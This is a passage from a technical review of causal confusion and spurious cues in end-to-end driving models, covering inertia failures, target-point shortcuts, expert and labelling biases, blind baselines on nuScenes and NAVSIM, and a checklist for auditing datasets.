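- By querying the expert, they collected states in which different choices of G led to the most disagreement, asked the expert what to do there, and favoured the choices that matched the answers.

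In the dashboard example, hiding the brake light from the model would improve its driving, while hiding the view through the windscreen would make it much worse. An expert shown a pedestrian while the brake light was off would still brake, which would be evidence against any G that relied on the light.

Both methods found the correct graph in MountainCar and the hopping task. The one that runs the policy needed only tens of attempts. The one that queries an expert needed far fewer answers than DAgger, the usual method of having an expert label the situations an imitator gets into. DAgger required hundreds of answers for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopping robot.

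The games were harder because their inputs were pixels. De Haan and colleagues first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 variables, each ideally describing one thing, such as the position of the ball. Running the policy then removed the harm from the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. In Pong, the search kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol. Expert queries did not work in the games. The researchers' explanation was that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for the reward.

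The result is strong evidence about the cause of the failure, because the researchers added the cue themselves and knew the right answer. The search is harder to use for driving, because letting a car try out bad choices of G is acceptable only in a simulator and a camera image isn't already separated into causes. When the researchers scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed several quantities, both methods did worse. In 2021, Wen and colleagues wanted to compare their approach with this one but found that it did not scale to their images.

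### Cars that stop and stay stopped

The speedometer reading can cause the same problem even when the model has no record of past actions. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) described the inertia problem, in which a car stops, for example at a red light, and then fails to start moving again.

If an expert waits at a light for 30 seconds and the recorder saves ten frames a second, the data will contain 300 frames with zero speed and no throttle, followed by perhaps two frames with throttle before the speed rises above zero. A network that learned "at zero speed, don't accelerate" would be right in more than 99% of these frames. On the road, a car driven by this network would stay stopped once its speed reached zero, because the network would never accelerate from there.

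Codevilla and colleagues collected 100 hours of driving by a programmed expert in one town in the CARLA simulator. Their network received a single image, the current speed and a route command. They tested it on their NoCrash benchmark, in which the car must reach a destination within a time limit and without a collision. They classed a failure as inertia if time ran out when the car had been standing still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds.

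Inertia failures became more common as the amount of training data increased. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that the variety in such a dataset grows too slowly compared with its most common behaviour. More hours from the same town mostly add more cruising and more waiting. They also give the share of drives that ended in a timeout, which includes inertia but can have other causes. These are the figures for streets without traffic:

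| Test conditions | Trained on 10 hours | Trained on 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Training town, new weather | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town, training weather | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% |

With ten times the data, the success rate in the last row fell from 90.7% to 55.3%. The car crossed 78% of traffic lights on red, compared with 64% for the network trained on 10 hours, so it wasn't being more careful at them. The increase appeared only when the town and the weather were both new, so a test that changed only one of them would have missed it.

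To reduce the problem, Codevilla and colleagues added a second output that had to predict the car's speed from the image alone. The hope was that this auxiliary task would make the network pick up visual signs of how fast a car would be going, such as free space ahead, a bend or the state of a traffic light, and depend less on the speed input. Success rates on NoCrash changed as follows:

| Traffic | Training conditions, without → with speed prediction | New town and weather, without → with speed prediction |
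|---|---|---|
| None | 92% → 97% | 66% → 90% |
| Regular | 72% → 83% | 54% → 56% |
| Dense | 28% → 42% | 13% → 24% |

The extra output clearly helped, although the two-point gain in regular traffic is no larger than the variation between repeated tests. Some cars still got stuck, and Codevilla and colleagues say the method is not a final solution. Both versions still received speed as an input, so the success rates don't show how much less the second version relied on it.

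Random variation between training runs can also look like a fix. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time more often. Anyone who compared only their inertia failures would have preferred the first.

A car that uses more throttle gets stuck less often but is more likely to hit something, so *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) reports inertia and collisions together. It counts a drive as an inertia failure only after the car has barely moved for at least 15 seconds. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from NoCrash.

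Both definitions apply only once a drive has failed. *Argus* (2025), a safety framework for end-to-end driving systems, instead checks each frame for a "stalling hazard", meaning that the car has almost stopped without a valid reason. This can reveal a car that hesitates for several seconds but moves off before the drive fails. The check requires a good list of valid reasons, including red lights, queues and pedestrians.

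### Why removing speed has a cost

The simplest repair, withholding the speed and using one image at a time, would also remove information the model sometimes needs to choose the right action. A photograph of a street looks much the same whether the car is moving or not. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 6 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 16 metres from 50 km/h. With a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a driver at 30 km/h has time to ease off, while a driver at 50 km/h must brake almost at once. A single image also doesn't show whether the car in front is pulling away or slowing down.

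Wen and colleagues measured the cost on the dense-traffic version of NoCrash. All of their networks already had the speed-prediction output. The table shows the percentage of drives they completed:

| Network | With speed input | Without speed input |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several images, with extra weight on change frames | 43.4% | 36.8% |

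Removing the speed input from the single-image network cut its success rate by more than three quarters. Adding earlier images hurt performance when the network also received the car's speed, but helped a great deal when they were its only source of information about movement.

The right-hand column also shows that an input can help and still lead to copying. Adding earlier images raised the success rate from 9.2% to 25.7%. Giving more weight to the change frames raised it by another 11 points with the same inputs, which suggests that the network had not been using the earlier images properly. So an engineer can't rule out a shortcut just because the model drives worse without the input.

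When Wen and colleagues weighted change frames too heavily, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane, because ordinary frames then had too little influence on training. This is another reason to report both scores. Later methods, covered in the section on repairs, try to keep the useful information about motion while removing what merely reveals the last action, or train the network in stages.

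### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Causal confusion remains unsolved in end-to-end driving. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) call it the most significant factor affecting closed-loop performance. They argue that cleaning up the inputs is not enough, because the expert's path is itself a noisy label. Drivers deviate from the lane centre out of habit or through small control errors, and nothing in the scene explains those deviations. Their method replaces points on the expert's path with nearby points on the lane centre, much as the PilotNet engineers did with hand-marked lanes. It also trains the planner to avoid the predicted positions of other road users.

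The resulting model completed 48.6% of the Bench2Drive routes, far more than the same architecture trained by imitation alone. This is good evidence for the training method as a whole, but weaker evidence that the model relies less on its own speed, since better lane-keeping and collision avoidance would also raise the success rate.

Theoretical work has tried to do without an expert who can answer questions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) decide which variables to hide by choosing the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that influences the expert. They applied it to two small control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a simple robot arm.

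Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, work from fixed recordings. They treat the problem as one of hidden influences, some of which the expert can observe and some of which act as noise on both the state and the recorded action. A gust of wind, for example, might move the car and also disturb the steering. If such noise dies away within k steps, then anything recorded at least k steps ago is unrelated to the present disturbance. They therefore look for a policy π that satisfies

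E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0,

where h_t is the history up to now and h_{t−k} is the history up to k steps ago. In words, the policy's errors must average to zero whatever the older history was. Ordinary training on the full history would also fit the noise.

The method needs no expert queries, but it does require knowing roughly how long the noise lasts. If k is large, the older history is also less informative about the present, which makes the policy harder to estimate. Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and a toy ticket-pricing task. It is not yet known whether it would work with camera images and traffic.

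The most direct recent measurement on a driving model comes from Tang and colleagues, who changed the speed input of two models on nuScenes recordings. One was VAD-tiny, a standard planner, and the other was the same planner with their causal training method. The figures are the average distance in metres between the planned and the recorded path:

| Speed given to the model | VAD-tiny | With causal training |
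|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 | 6.01 |

The error rose by fewer metres in the repaired model, which Tang and colleagues interpret as a reduced dependence on speed. However, at zero speed the error was about nine times the normal error in both models, so a large dependence remained. The clearest improvement was at 100 m/s (360 km/h), a speed that no ordinary recording contains.

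Even a perfect planner would not score 0.54 metres in every row. When the speed input is zero, it should plan a shorter path than the recorded one, because a stationary car needs time to gain speed. The test therefore measures how much a planner relies on the speed input, but not whether it uses speed to work out how far the car can travel or to predict what the driver will do next. One could separate these uses by keeping the speed correct and adding a reason to brake, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. A planner that uses speed properly would shorten its path, while one that mainly continues the current motion would hardly change it.

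## Checking the data for cues in the route, the demonstrations and the scenery

Speed and past actions reach a driving model as a few numbers, so an engineer can test them one at a time. Other artefacts are harder to list. They come from how people specified the route, programmed the expert, labelled the objects or chose which drives to keep, and some show up only when someone compares many recordings.

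### Target points

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger began by asking why the best models in CARLA finished most of their routes. Models trained by imitation should drift off course on routes of about 1.5 km, because small steering errors add up and the recordings rarely show how to correct them.

To find out why, they trained two versions of TransFuser, which combines camera and laser scanner data. One received the next target point and the other a route command. Target points lay in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average, whereas a command doesn't indicate where the lane is. They also trained the command version with extra images from a shifted and rotated camera, a common way to teach a model to recover when it drifts off course.

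| Route input | Shifted views in training | Driving score | Route completed | Route departures per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | No | 32 | 56% | 0.86 |
| Command | Yes | 35 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 39 | 84% | 0.00 |

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The scores varied a lot between training runs, but the gap in route completion was much larger than that variation.

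Steering towards the target point fits every recording, because the expert's path always passes through the points. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, TransFuser and another CARLA model, LAV, planned paths to the nearest point. In the supplement to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, TransFuser and a third model, TCP, also planned paths to the nearest point from the pavement. A nearby point leads the car back to the middle of the lane, so steering towards the points cancels the accumulated error about every 30 metres.

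Steering straight towards a point on the route fails when the point is far away. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a straight line to a point 5 metres ahead stays within about 6 cm of the lane's centre line. A line to a point 30 metres ahead strays by up to 2.3 metres, more than half the width of a lane. At night in one of the test towns, both TransFuser and TCP steered towards a distant point instead of following the street and drove into the opposing lane.

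TransFuser's auxiliary map of the road was quite accurate in that situation, but its planned path was not. The encoder, which turns sensor data into features, had evidently captured the road's layout, but the decoder, which turns features into a path, made little use of it. TransFuser averaged an 8 by 8 grid of features into a single list of numbers before planning, which made it hard to recover where anything was. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can draw on individual cells and their positions. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per km. Such objects stand outside the lanes in CARLA, so the car was keeping to its lane better. Adding the shifted camera views cut these collisions further, to 0.10 per km.

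The problem persisted even with a better decoder. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) studied TransFuser++, a successor that already had a transformer decoder. When the target point was in an adjacent lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic, even if the point lay inside an obstacle. When the point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the model failed to plan a coherent path. These failures also occurred in clear weather with little traffic, so poor visibility can't explain them.

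Nguyen and colleagues blamed two features of the design. A single point doesn't specify how the car should get there, for example when it should change lanes. The model also added the point late, in a small recurrent layer that adjusted the path after the decoder had processed the scene. Removing this layer and supplying the point together with the scene features raised the driving score from 34.1 to 40.7 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of about 2 km each. Supplying the previous, current and next points raised it to 42.1.

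Extra target points may not help without the change in design. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) had earlier given TransFuser++ two target points instead of one, and its score on their test routes fell from 85 to 82. Nguyen and colleagues' repair also made their model leave the route more often, because it no longer steered sharply back towards the next point.

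Target points can also differ between training and testing. In Bench2Drive's training data, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found the point at a median distance of 4.94 metres, and between 4.06 and 6.60 metres in 90% of frames. The benchmark's test software puts it about ten times farther ahead and moves it in jumps of tens of metres. At 5 metres, steering straight at the point nearly always matches the expert's driving, so a network sees few training examples where that rule is wrong. At 50 metres, the same rule would cut the corner by 6.7 metres on the bend with a 50-metre radius.

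The mismatch also affects commands. The test software reads them from the same place on the route, so a "turn right" can arrive early. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues brought the distances closer to those in training and tested VAD and UniAD, another standard planner, on ten routes. VAD's driving score rose from 52.5 to 59.3 and UniAD's from 19.8 to 26.1. UniAD had scored 53.4 when the benchmark's controller could still steer toward the target point for it. A program that used no sensors and drove toward the point at a constant speed scored 48.6, so much of UniAD's original score may have come from the controller.

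Before training, an engineer can measure how far the expert's path departs from a straight line to the target point in each frame. If the two agree to within, say, 30 cm in nearly all frames, the data do little to discourage the model from steering straight at the point. It also helps to plot the distances to the target point in the training data against those in the test software.

### Commands inferred from the expert's path

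Recordings of real driving seldom include the driver's intended route. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that dataset makers infer the navigation command from the path the driver went on to take. The command can therefore reveal part of the path the model is supposed to predict, and it can also be wrong. One car went straight on at a roundabout but was labelled "turn left" because it had moved sideways on the way round. Another changed lanes to prepare for a distant turn while its label was still "go forward".

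TransFuser hardly relied on navigation commands. Its NAVSIM score barely changed when Hua and colleagues gave it random or wrong commands, and it rose when they removed the commands. They conclude that current models fail to use navigation information. But most four-second scenes may offer only one sensible way to go, in which case the benchmark seldom requires a command.

A more detailed description of the route, with a line along the road ahead and turn-by-turn instructions, raised TransFuser's score from 84.0 to 85.5. Some of this gain may come from a new leak, because Hua and colleagues calculated the timing of the instructions from the recorded future path. They added noise to the route line to limit the problem.

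Holtz and colleagues gave their model commands rather than target points, and it sometimes ignored an instruction to change lanes and took the wrong exit. They note that target points would help, but would make the car depend more on knowing its exact position on the map.

An engineer can find mislabelled commands by deriving them again from a map and the drive's destination, then looking at the frames where the new commands differ from the original ones.

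### Experts that react to what the camera cannot see

In CARLA the expert is usually a program that reads the positions of all objects directly from the simulator. Zimmerlin and colleagues used an expert called PDM-Lite, which slowed down for pedestrians about to step out from behind a parked vehicle, when they were barely visible in the camera image. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and harder, so that it stopped about 4 metres from a pedestrian who was easier to see. Models that learned from the adjusted expert hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the expert itself hit them as often as before.

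When the expert brakes for pedestrians the cameras cannot yet see, the network may not learn to brake for pedestrians itself, even though early braking sounds like the safer lesson. Suppose the expert passes 100 parked vans, and five of them hide a pedestrian. It slows for those five and passes the other 95 at full speed. All 100 vans look alike in the camera images, so the network's best prediction is to keep going. By the time one of the five pedestrians comes into view, the expert is already moving slowly. The data therefore contain no frame in which a fast car meets a visible pedestrian, so the network gets no example of an emergency stop. If the expert slowed for every van, the network could at least learn to treat parked vans as a cue to slow down.

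Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a failure of this kind at night. The headlights lit up a pedestrian only a few frames before the collision. The expert would have braked before the pedestrian became visible, so the model had probably never learned to brake at that moment.

Nguyen and colleagues redesigned the expert more thoroughly. Their expert ignores road users and traffic lights that are outside the camera's view or that darkness or weather would hide. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across traffic, it leaves more room for oncoming cars, because a model that relies on sensors can't judge their speed exactly. They trained TransFuser++ on equal amounts of data from the old and new experts. Switching to the new expert's data raised the model's driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The two experts themselves scored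 about the same, so the gain must have come from demonstrations that were easier to copy.

If the expert brakes for a reason that is not visible in the image, training will favour whatever visible feature happened to accompany the braking, such as a particular street corner. The hidden reason does not add this spurious cue to the image, but it makes the cue more useful for predicting the braking.

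In a simulator, the engineer can log which object triggered each braking onset and count how many of its pixels appeared in the camera image. With human drivers, someone has to try to identify the reason for a sample of onsets from the images alone. It is unclear how much of Nguyen and colleagues' method would carry over to human demonstrations. Scripted experts can also be too rigid, a problem covered in the section on changing one thing in the scene.

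### Weights that hide the important stops

TransFuser++ chooses among eight target speeds, from 0 to 20 m/s. Its training weighted rarer speeds more heavily, as is usual for unbalanced data. Standing still was the most common, so its weight was 0.29, compared with 4.43 for 13.89 m/s (50 km/h).

This has a larger effect than it may seem. Training with such weights pushes the network's probability for speed k towards

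q_k = w_k · p_k / Σ_j w_j · p_j,

where w_k is the weight and p_k is how often the expert chose that speed in scenes that look the same. If the expert stopped in half of these scenes and drove at 50 km/h in the rest, the network would give stopping a probability of only 0.29 / (0.29 + 4.43) ≈ 6%.

Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85. Zimmerlin and colleagues believe that the weights encouraged a shortcut. Many of the frames at zero speed show a car waiting at a red light, and losing some of them does no harm. But the same class includes the short stops for pedestrians and stop signs, and the low weight also reduced the penalty for ignoring those.

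The extra weight that Wen and colleagues put on change frames avoids this problem, because it depends on whether the expert's action was predictable from earlier ones, not on how common the action is. Zimmerlin and colleagues' own filter is similar. It keeps every frame in which the target speed changes by more than 0.1 m/s or the direction of the path by more than half a degree, plus a random 14% of the others. They trained on the remaining 51% of the data for twice as many passes to compensate, and the score on the official CARLA leaderboard rose from 5.2 to 5.6. This small gain mainly shows that the discarded frames were redundant.

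Anyone who wants to use weights can first add up the weights of the frames in which the expert starts to brake. If these frames make up a smaller share of the total weight than of the dataset, the weighting reduces the influence of the most important decisions on training.

### Missing labels and predictable hazards

Many models learn to detect objects as an auxiliary task, and errors in the object labels can create a cue for the planner. Holtz and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's training set, which has more than 13,000 recorded episodes, labels parked cars in only two of its towns. A network trained on these labels has to detect a car in traffic but ignore a similar one parked at the kerb. Its features then separate static cars from moving ones, and the planner can learn to disregard the static ones without judging whether they might pull out.

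Holtz and colleagues did not test whether any planner does this. They recorded new drives instead of using the dataset, which also has misplaced boxes around many pedestrians and traffic signs. To find missing labels, an engineer can run a separate object detector over the images and count detections that have no label, by town and by whether the object ever moves.

CARLA training routes are often short, with one staged hazard each. If the hazard always comes at about the same distance from the start, a model can use that distance to predict when to brake. A plot of braking onsets against distance from the start would show whether a dataset has this regularity. To avoid this regularity, Holtz and colleagues wrote a program that places hazards at varying distances along many different routes, so that models are less likely to learn when or where to expect one.

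### Drives that ended safely

People who record driving data usually prevent collisions, and staging large numbers of crashes would be too dangerous. As a result, nearly all the dangerous situations in the recordings end well, which statisticians call survivorship bias.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines the consequences for world models. A driving model outputs an action, while a world model takes the current scene and a proposed action and predicts what will happen next, in this case as a short video. A car can use these predictions to compare several paths before choosing one.

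When given dashcam footage from shortly before real collisions, two existing world models, Vista and GEM, often generated a future without a collision.

The data lack dangerous actions as well as bad outcomes. Drivers nearly always brake for a pedestrian, so the recordings hardly ever show what happens when they don't. A world model that has to predict the result of not braking must extrapolate from ordinary driving, which makes the dangerous path look as safe as the cautious one. A driving model is affected less directly, because the braking it copies from a near miss is still the right action, though it has few such examples to learn from.

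As a remedy, the researchers trained a world model on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The new model predicted collisions more faithfully, with a fairly low rate of false alarms. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes where only one of two driving models had proposed a successful path, the new model picked out that path more reliably than Vista did.

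Mixing datasets in this way can introduce a new spurious cue. About 78% of the clips from the accident collection show a crash, while nuScenes has almost none, so a model could predict a crash from the look of the footage. The researchers guarded against this by including 50 collision-free clips from the accident collection in their tests.

A suitable check is to tabulate dangerous situations by the driver's action and the outcome. Where a cell is empty, the data has no examples and a model would have to extrapolate. Counting the situations by footage source as well shows whether nearly all the crashes come from one source.

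### Straight roads and roadside objects

Most driving is straight, which biases a steering network towards small angles. In *Arguing Machines* (2017), Fridman, Ding and colleagues corrected for this in 420 hours of recordings from Tesla cars on Autopilot. They sorted the frames by steering angle into bins one degree wide and kept no more frames from any bin than the smallest bin held, which left about 150,000 of the 45 million frames. The survivorship-bias researchers instead repeated clips of turns five times, which reduced straight driving to 37% of the training set. *Driving on Memory* (2026) reports that the imbalance is smaller in Bench2Drive than in nuScenes.

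Balancing a dataset by steering angle can strengthen spurious cues in the scenery. If most left-hand bends come from one tree-lined road, repeating those frames also repeats the trees, which makes trees a better predictor of steering left. An engineer should therefore count the different places, as well as the frames, that supply each range of steering angles.

In *Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested whether the roadside affects steering. They trained a small network on 33,700 images from a racing simulator without other traffic, then covered parts of the test images. Covering the sky made almost no difference to the steering, while covering the road made it useless. Covering the roadside, with its grass, trees and buildings, changed the steering somewhat, although it still followed the human driver's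 general pattern.

They also trained separate networks with one part of the image covered throughout, and then let them drive with the full view. One test track had a simple shape but a mixture of grass and sand beside the road:

| Covered during training | Time on the track |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Finished |
| Sky | 331 seconds |
| Roadside | 128 seconds |
| Road | 13 seconds |

Yang and colleagues concluded that roadside information helps a network to cope with new places. A simpler explanation is that a network trained on images without grass or sand has not learned to ignore them. The results for the sky support this, because the network trained on full images hardly relied on the sky, yet the one trained without it left the track when the sky reappeared. If engineers remove part of the image for training, they should also remove it on the road.

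The experiment is also only weak evidence of a spurious cue, because the edge of the grass shows where the road ends. Trees are a clearer case. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Self-Driving Approach Independent of Irrelevant Roadside Objects With Auto-Encoder*, point out that the number of trees varies greatly between stretches of highway, so a network that drives well in its training scenes may fail elsewhere. They trained a separate network to filter roadside objects such as trees out of the image before it reached the steering network.

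Traffic cones caused a more dangerous failure in Zimmerlin and colleagues' tests. TransFuser++ used the oncoming lane to pass a construction site, and it planned to move back for as long as its camera showed the cones. Once they left the image, it stayed in that lane and often hit oncoming traffic. The laser scanner still detected the cones, so the researchers suspect that the model relied too much on the camera. The car needed to move back because it was on the wrong side of the road, whether or not cones were visible. It would be useful to count how many training frames show the expert moving back after the cones have left the image.

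### Weather and camera position

Weather becomes a cue when it correlates with how the car is driven, for example if all the rainy recordings come from one slow city route. Tabulating speed, braking and steering by weather, time of day and place will reveal such correlations before training.

Adding artificial rain or glare to recorded images is a common test after training, but a small change in the output does not prove that a model is safe. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a steering network similar to PilotNet with 41 kinds of image change, including weather effects and pasted objects, first on recordings and then in a real car on a 450-metre street without lane markings. Some changes that had little effect on the recordings still caused failures on the road. Heavy rain or fog also hides the road, so a network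 may drive worse in these conditions even if it was not using the weather as a cue.

The camera's position can also be a cue, as the distortions in PilotNet's shifted training images showed. The engineers had already mentioned such distortions in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) but did not consider them a big problem for training.

Differences between recording cars can have a similar effect. If one car has a higher camera and did most of the motorway driving, the view of its bonnet predicts motorway speeds. To check, an engineer can cover the road in the images and train a small network to identify the recording car, or the amount of artificial shift, from what remains. If the network succeeds, the engineer can then compare how the expert drove in each group.

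Scripted experts create another regularity by keeping almost exactly to the middle of the lane. The lane then always appears in the same position, and the training data rarely show how to return from anywhere else. Holtz and colleagues counter this by randomly rotating the model's map of its surroundings by up to 22.5 degrees and shifting it by up to 0.75 metres.

### A checklist for the dataset

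These checks need only the recordings and, in some cases, a small auxiliary network.

| Artefact | Origin | Symptom in driving | Check before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target point always close to the car | Route software for data collection | Car cuts turns or steers at the point through obstacles | Compare the expert's path with a straight line to the point; compare distances in training and testing |
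| Command that reveals or misstates the route | Dataset makers infer it from the expert's path | Wrong exits, missed lane changes | Derive commands again from a map |
| Braking for hidden objects | Expert reads the simulator's data | Late or no braking for pedestrians | Count visible pixels of the object behind each braking onset |
| Low weight on stopping | Weights based on how common each speed is | Car skips short stops | Add up the weight of frames in which braking starts |
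| Parked cars without labels | Incomplete annotation | Car may ignore a parked car that pulls out | Count unlabelled detections by town and movement |
| Hazards at predictable distances | Short, staged routes | Car may react to the distance instead of the hazard | Plot braking onsets against distance from the start |
| Only safe endings | Drivers prevent most crashes | World model predicts safe outcomes for dangerous actions | Count dangerous situations by action, outcome and source |
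| Mostly straight driving | Ordinary roads | Too little steering in bends | Count frames and places for each range of angles |
| Scenery or weather tied to an action | Few roads or recording days | Driving changes with the roadside or the weather | Tabulate actions by place, weather and time of day |
| Camera position or image distortion | Different cars, artificial shifts | Good simulator scores but unstable driving on the road | Try to identify the car or the shift with the road covered |
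| Expert always in mid-lane | Scripted driving | Car fails to recover after drifting | Plot the expert's position and angle in the lane |

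## Measuring how well a model can score without seeing the traffic

The small network described earlier, trained without images, shows how much of a dataset's driving is predictable without them. A blind baseline applies the same idea to a whole benchmark by measuring how high a model can score with no camera view of the current scene.

### How to build a blind baseline

The usual procedure has three steps:

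1. Disconnect the planner from the camera features, then retrain or fine-tune the model on the same recordings.
2. Score it on the benchmark's ordinary test, alongside the recorded human and a trivial driver that just holds its speed and direction.
3. Add back one kind of information, such as acceleration, the route command or a map. Retrain and score again.

Retraining a model without an input measures how well it can perform without that input, while corrupting the input of a trained model measures how much that model relies on it. In *NAVSIM*, TransFuser scored about 84 with the car's speed and acceleration as inputs and 81.8 after retraining without them. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) set the speed input of a trained VAD model to zero during testing, and the model's NAVSIM score fell from 81.2 to 51.5. The two drops are not strictly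 comparable because the models differ.

### Blind networks on nuScenes

The best-known early example is AD-MLP, a small network that Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. Its input was just 21 numbers, describing the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. From these it predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues added the inputs one at a time:

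| Model | Average distance from recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past path only | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| With acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| With acceleration and speed | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| With acceleration, speed and command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| UniAD, with cameras | 1.03 m | 0.31% |

The blind network came closer to the human's path than either camera model. Part of its last improvement may come from a leak, because the command was "turn left" whenever the recorded car moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. VAD had fewer collisions, but only by two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision check was also crude, dividing the road into half-metre squares, and about 2% of the human drivers' own paths appeared to hit something. Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy and presented the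 result as a criticism of the test.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to using the past path as an input because a human driver had produced it. This input also encourages a model to copy past actions, as described earlier. Their Ego-MLP used only ego status. They also measured how often the planned path crossed the edge of the road. They checked for collisions on a finer grid, so their collision rates differ from those above.

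| Model | Average distance from recorded path | Collision rate | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, blind | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

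On the first two measures, the camera models matched the blind network only when they also received ego status. The third measure better distinguished the camera models from the blind network, because ego status doesn't include where the road ends. Most of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing the current motion usually works.

This imbalance can hide the benefit of seeing the road. When Li and colleagues added a map-drawing task to their own simple camera planner, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%.

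### How NAVSIM removed the easy scenes

NAVSIM was designed to prevent such results. In its source recordings, a trivial driver that held its speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human driver. NAVSIM excludes every scene in which the trivial driver scored above 80%, along with scenes in which the human scored below 80%, which often had faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the trivial driver scored 22% and the human 95%. NAVSIM also derives the route command from the lane map instead of the human driver's future path.

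The score itself no longer measures distance from the human's path. For each scene it is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12,

where every term lies between 0 and 1. Progress compares the distance covered with what a rule-based planner judged safely possible, and the safety margin depends on the time left before a possible collision.

A network given only ego status scored 65.6 on the new test, while all the models with sensors scored above 83. The designers concluded that ego status alone was no longer enough for a competitive result.

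However, the filter removes only scenes that a car can handle at constant speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary queue, and its driver has already begun to brake at 2.5 m/s². The trivial driver would hit the queue, so the scene stays in the benchmark. A network that receives the acceleration can continue braking at that rate and stop after four seconds and 20 metres without seeing the queue.

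### Driving from memories of the same place

The strongest blind baseline so far comes from *Driving on Memory*, by Löwens, Funke and Condurache. They wanted to separate the static surroundings that a camera shows, such as lanes and crossings, from the current traffic. Their model, MemoryDrivoR, can use images from other drives through the same place but receives none from the test scene.

It builds on DrivoR, a camera-based planner that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Driving on Registers*. DrivoR compresses its camera images into a short list of feature vectors, called tokens. One part of the planner uses these tokens to propose several paths, and another predicts each path's score. The car follows the path with the highest predicted score.

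MemoryDrivoR replaces the tokens from the current images in four steps:

1. Before the test, DrivoR's image encoder processes the training recordings. A memory bank stores the 64 tokens from each frame with the car's position and heading.
2. At test time, the model looks up its current position and retrieves up to ten memories from within 20 metres, at most one from each drive.
3. It calculates where each memory was recorded relative to the car. If T_m and T_t are matrices that describe the position and heading of the memory and of the car, the relative position is T_t⁻¹ T_m. The model adds this information to the tokens, so that the planner can tell, for example, that a view comes from eight metres further on.
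4. A small network compresses each memory from 64 tokens to eight and passes them to the planner.

Löwens and colleagues trained the new parts from scratch and fine-tuned DrivoR's planner on memories for five more passes through the data. Most of the retrieved memories came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene, so they could show a crossing but not who was on it during the test scene. The compression also removed some of the outdated traffic. When the researchers trained separate networks to reconstruct the scene from the tokens, compression reduced accuracy only from 49.7 to 49.1 for the map, but from 10.9 to 7.9 for road users.

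These are the results on the first version of NAVSIM, with three of the component scores:

| Driver | No collision | On the road | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 68.0 | 57.8 | 19.4 | 20.7 |
| Ego-status network | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| DrivoR without cameras | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
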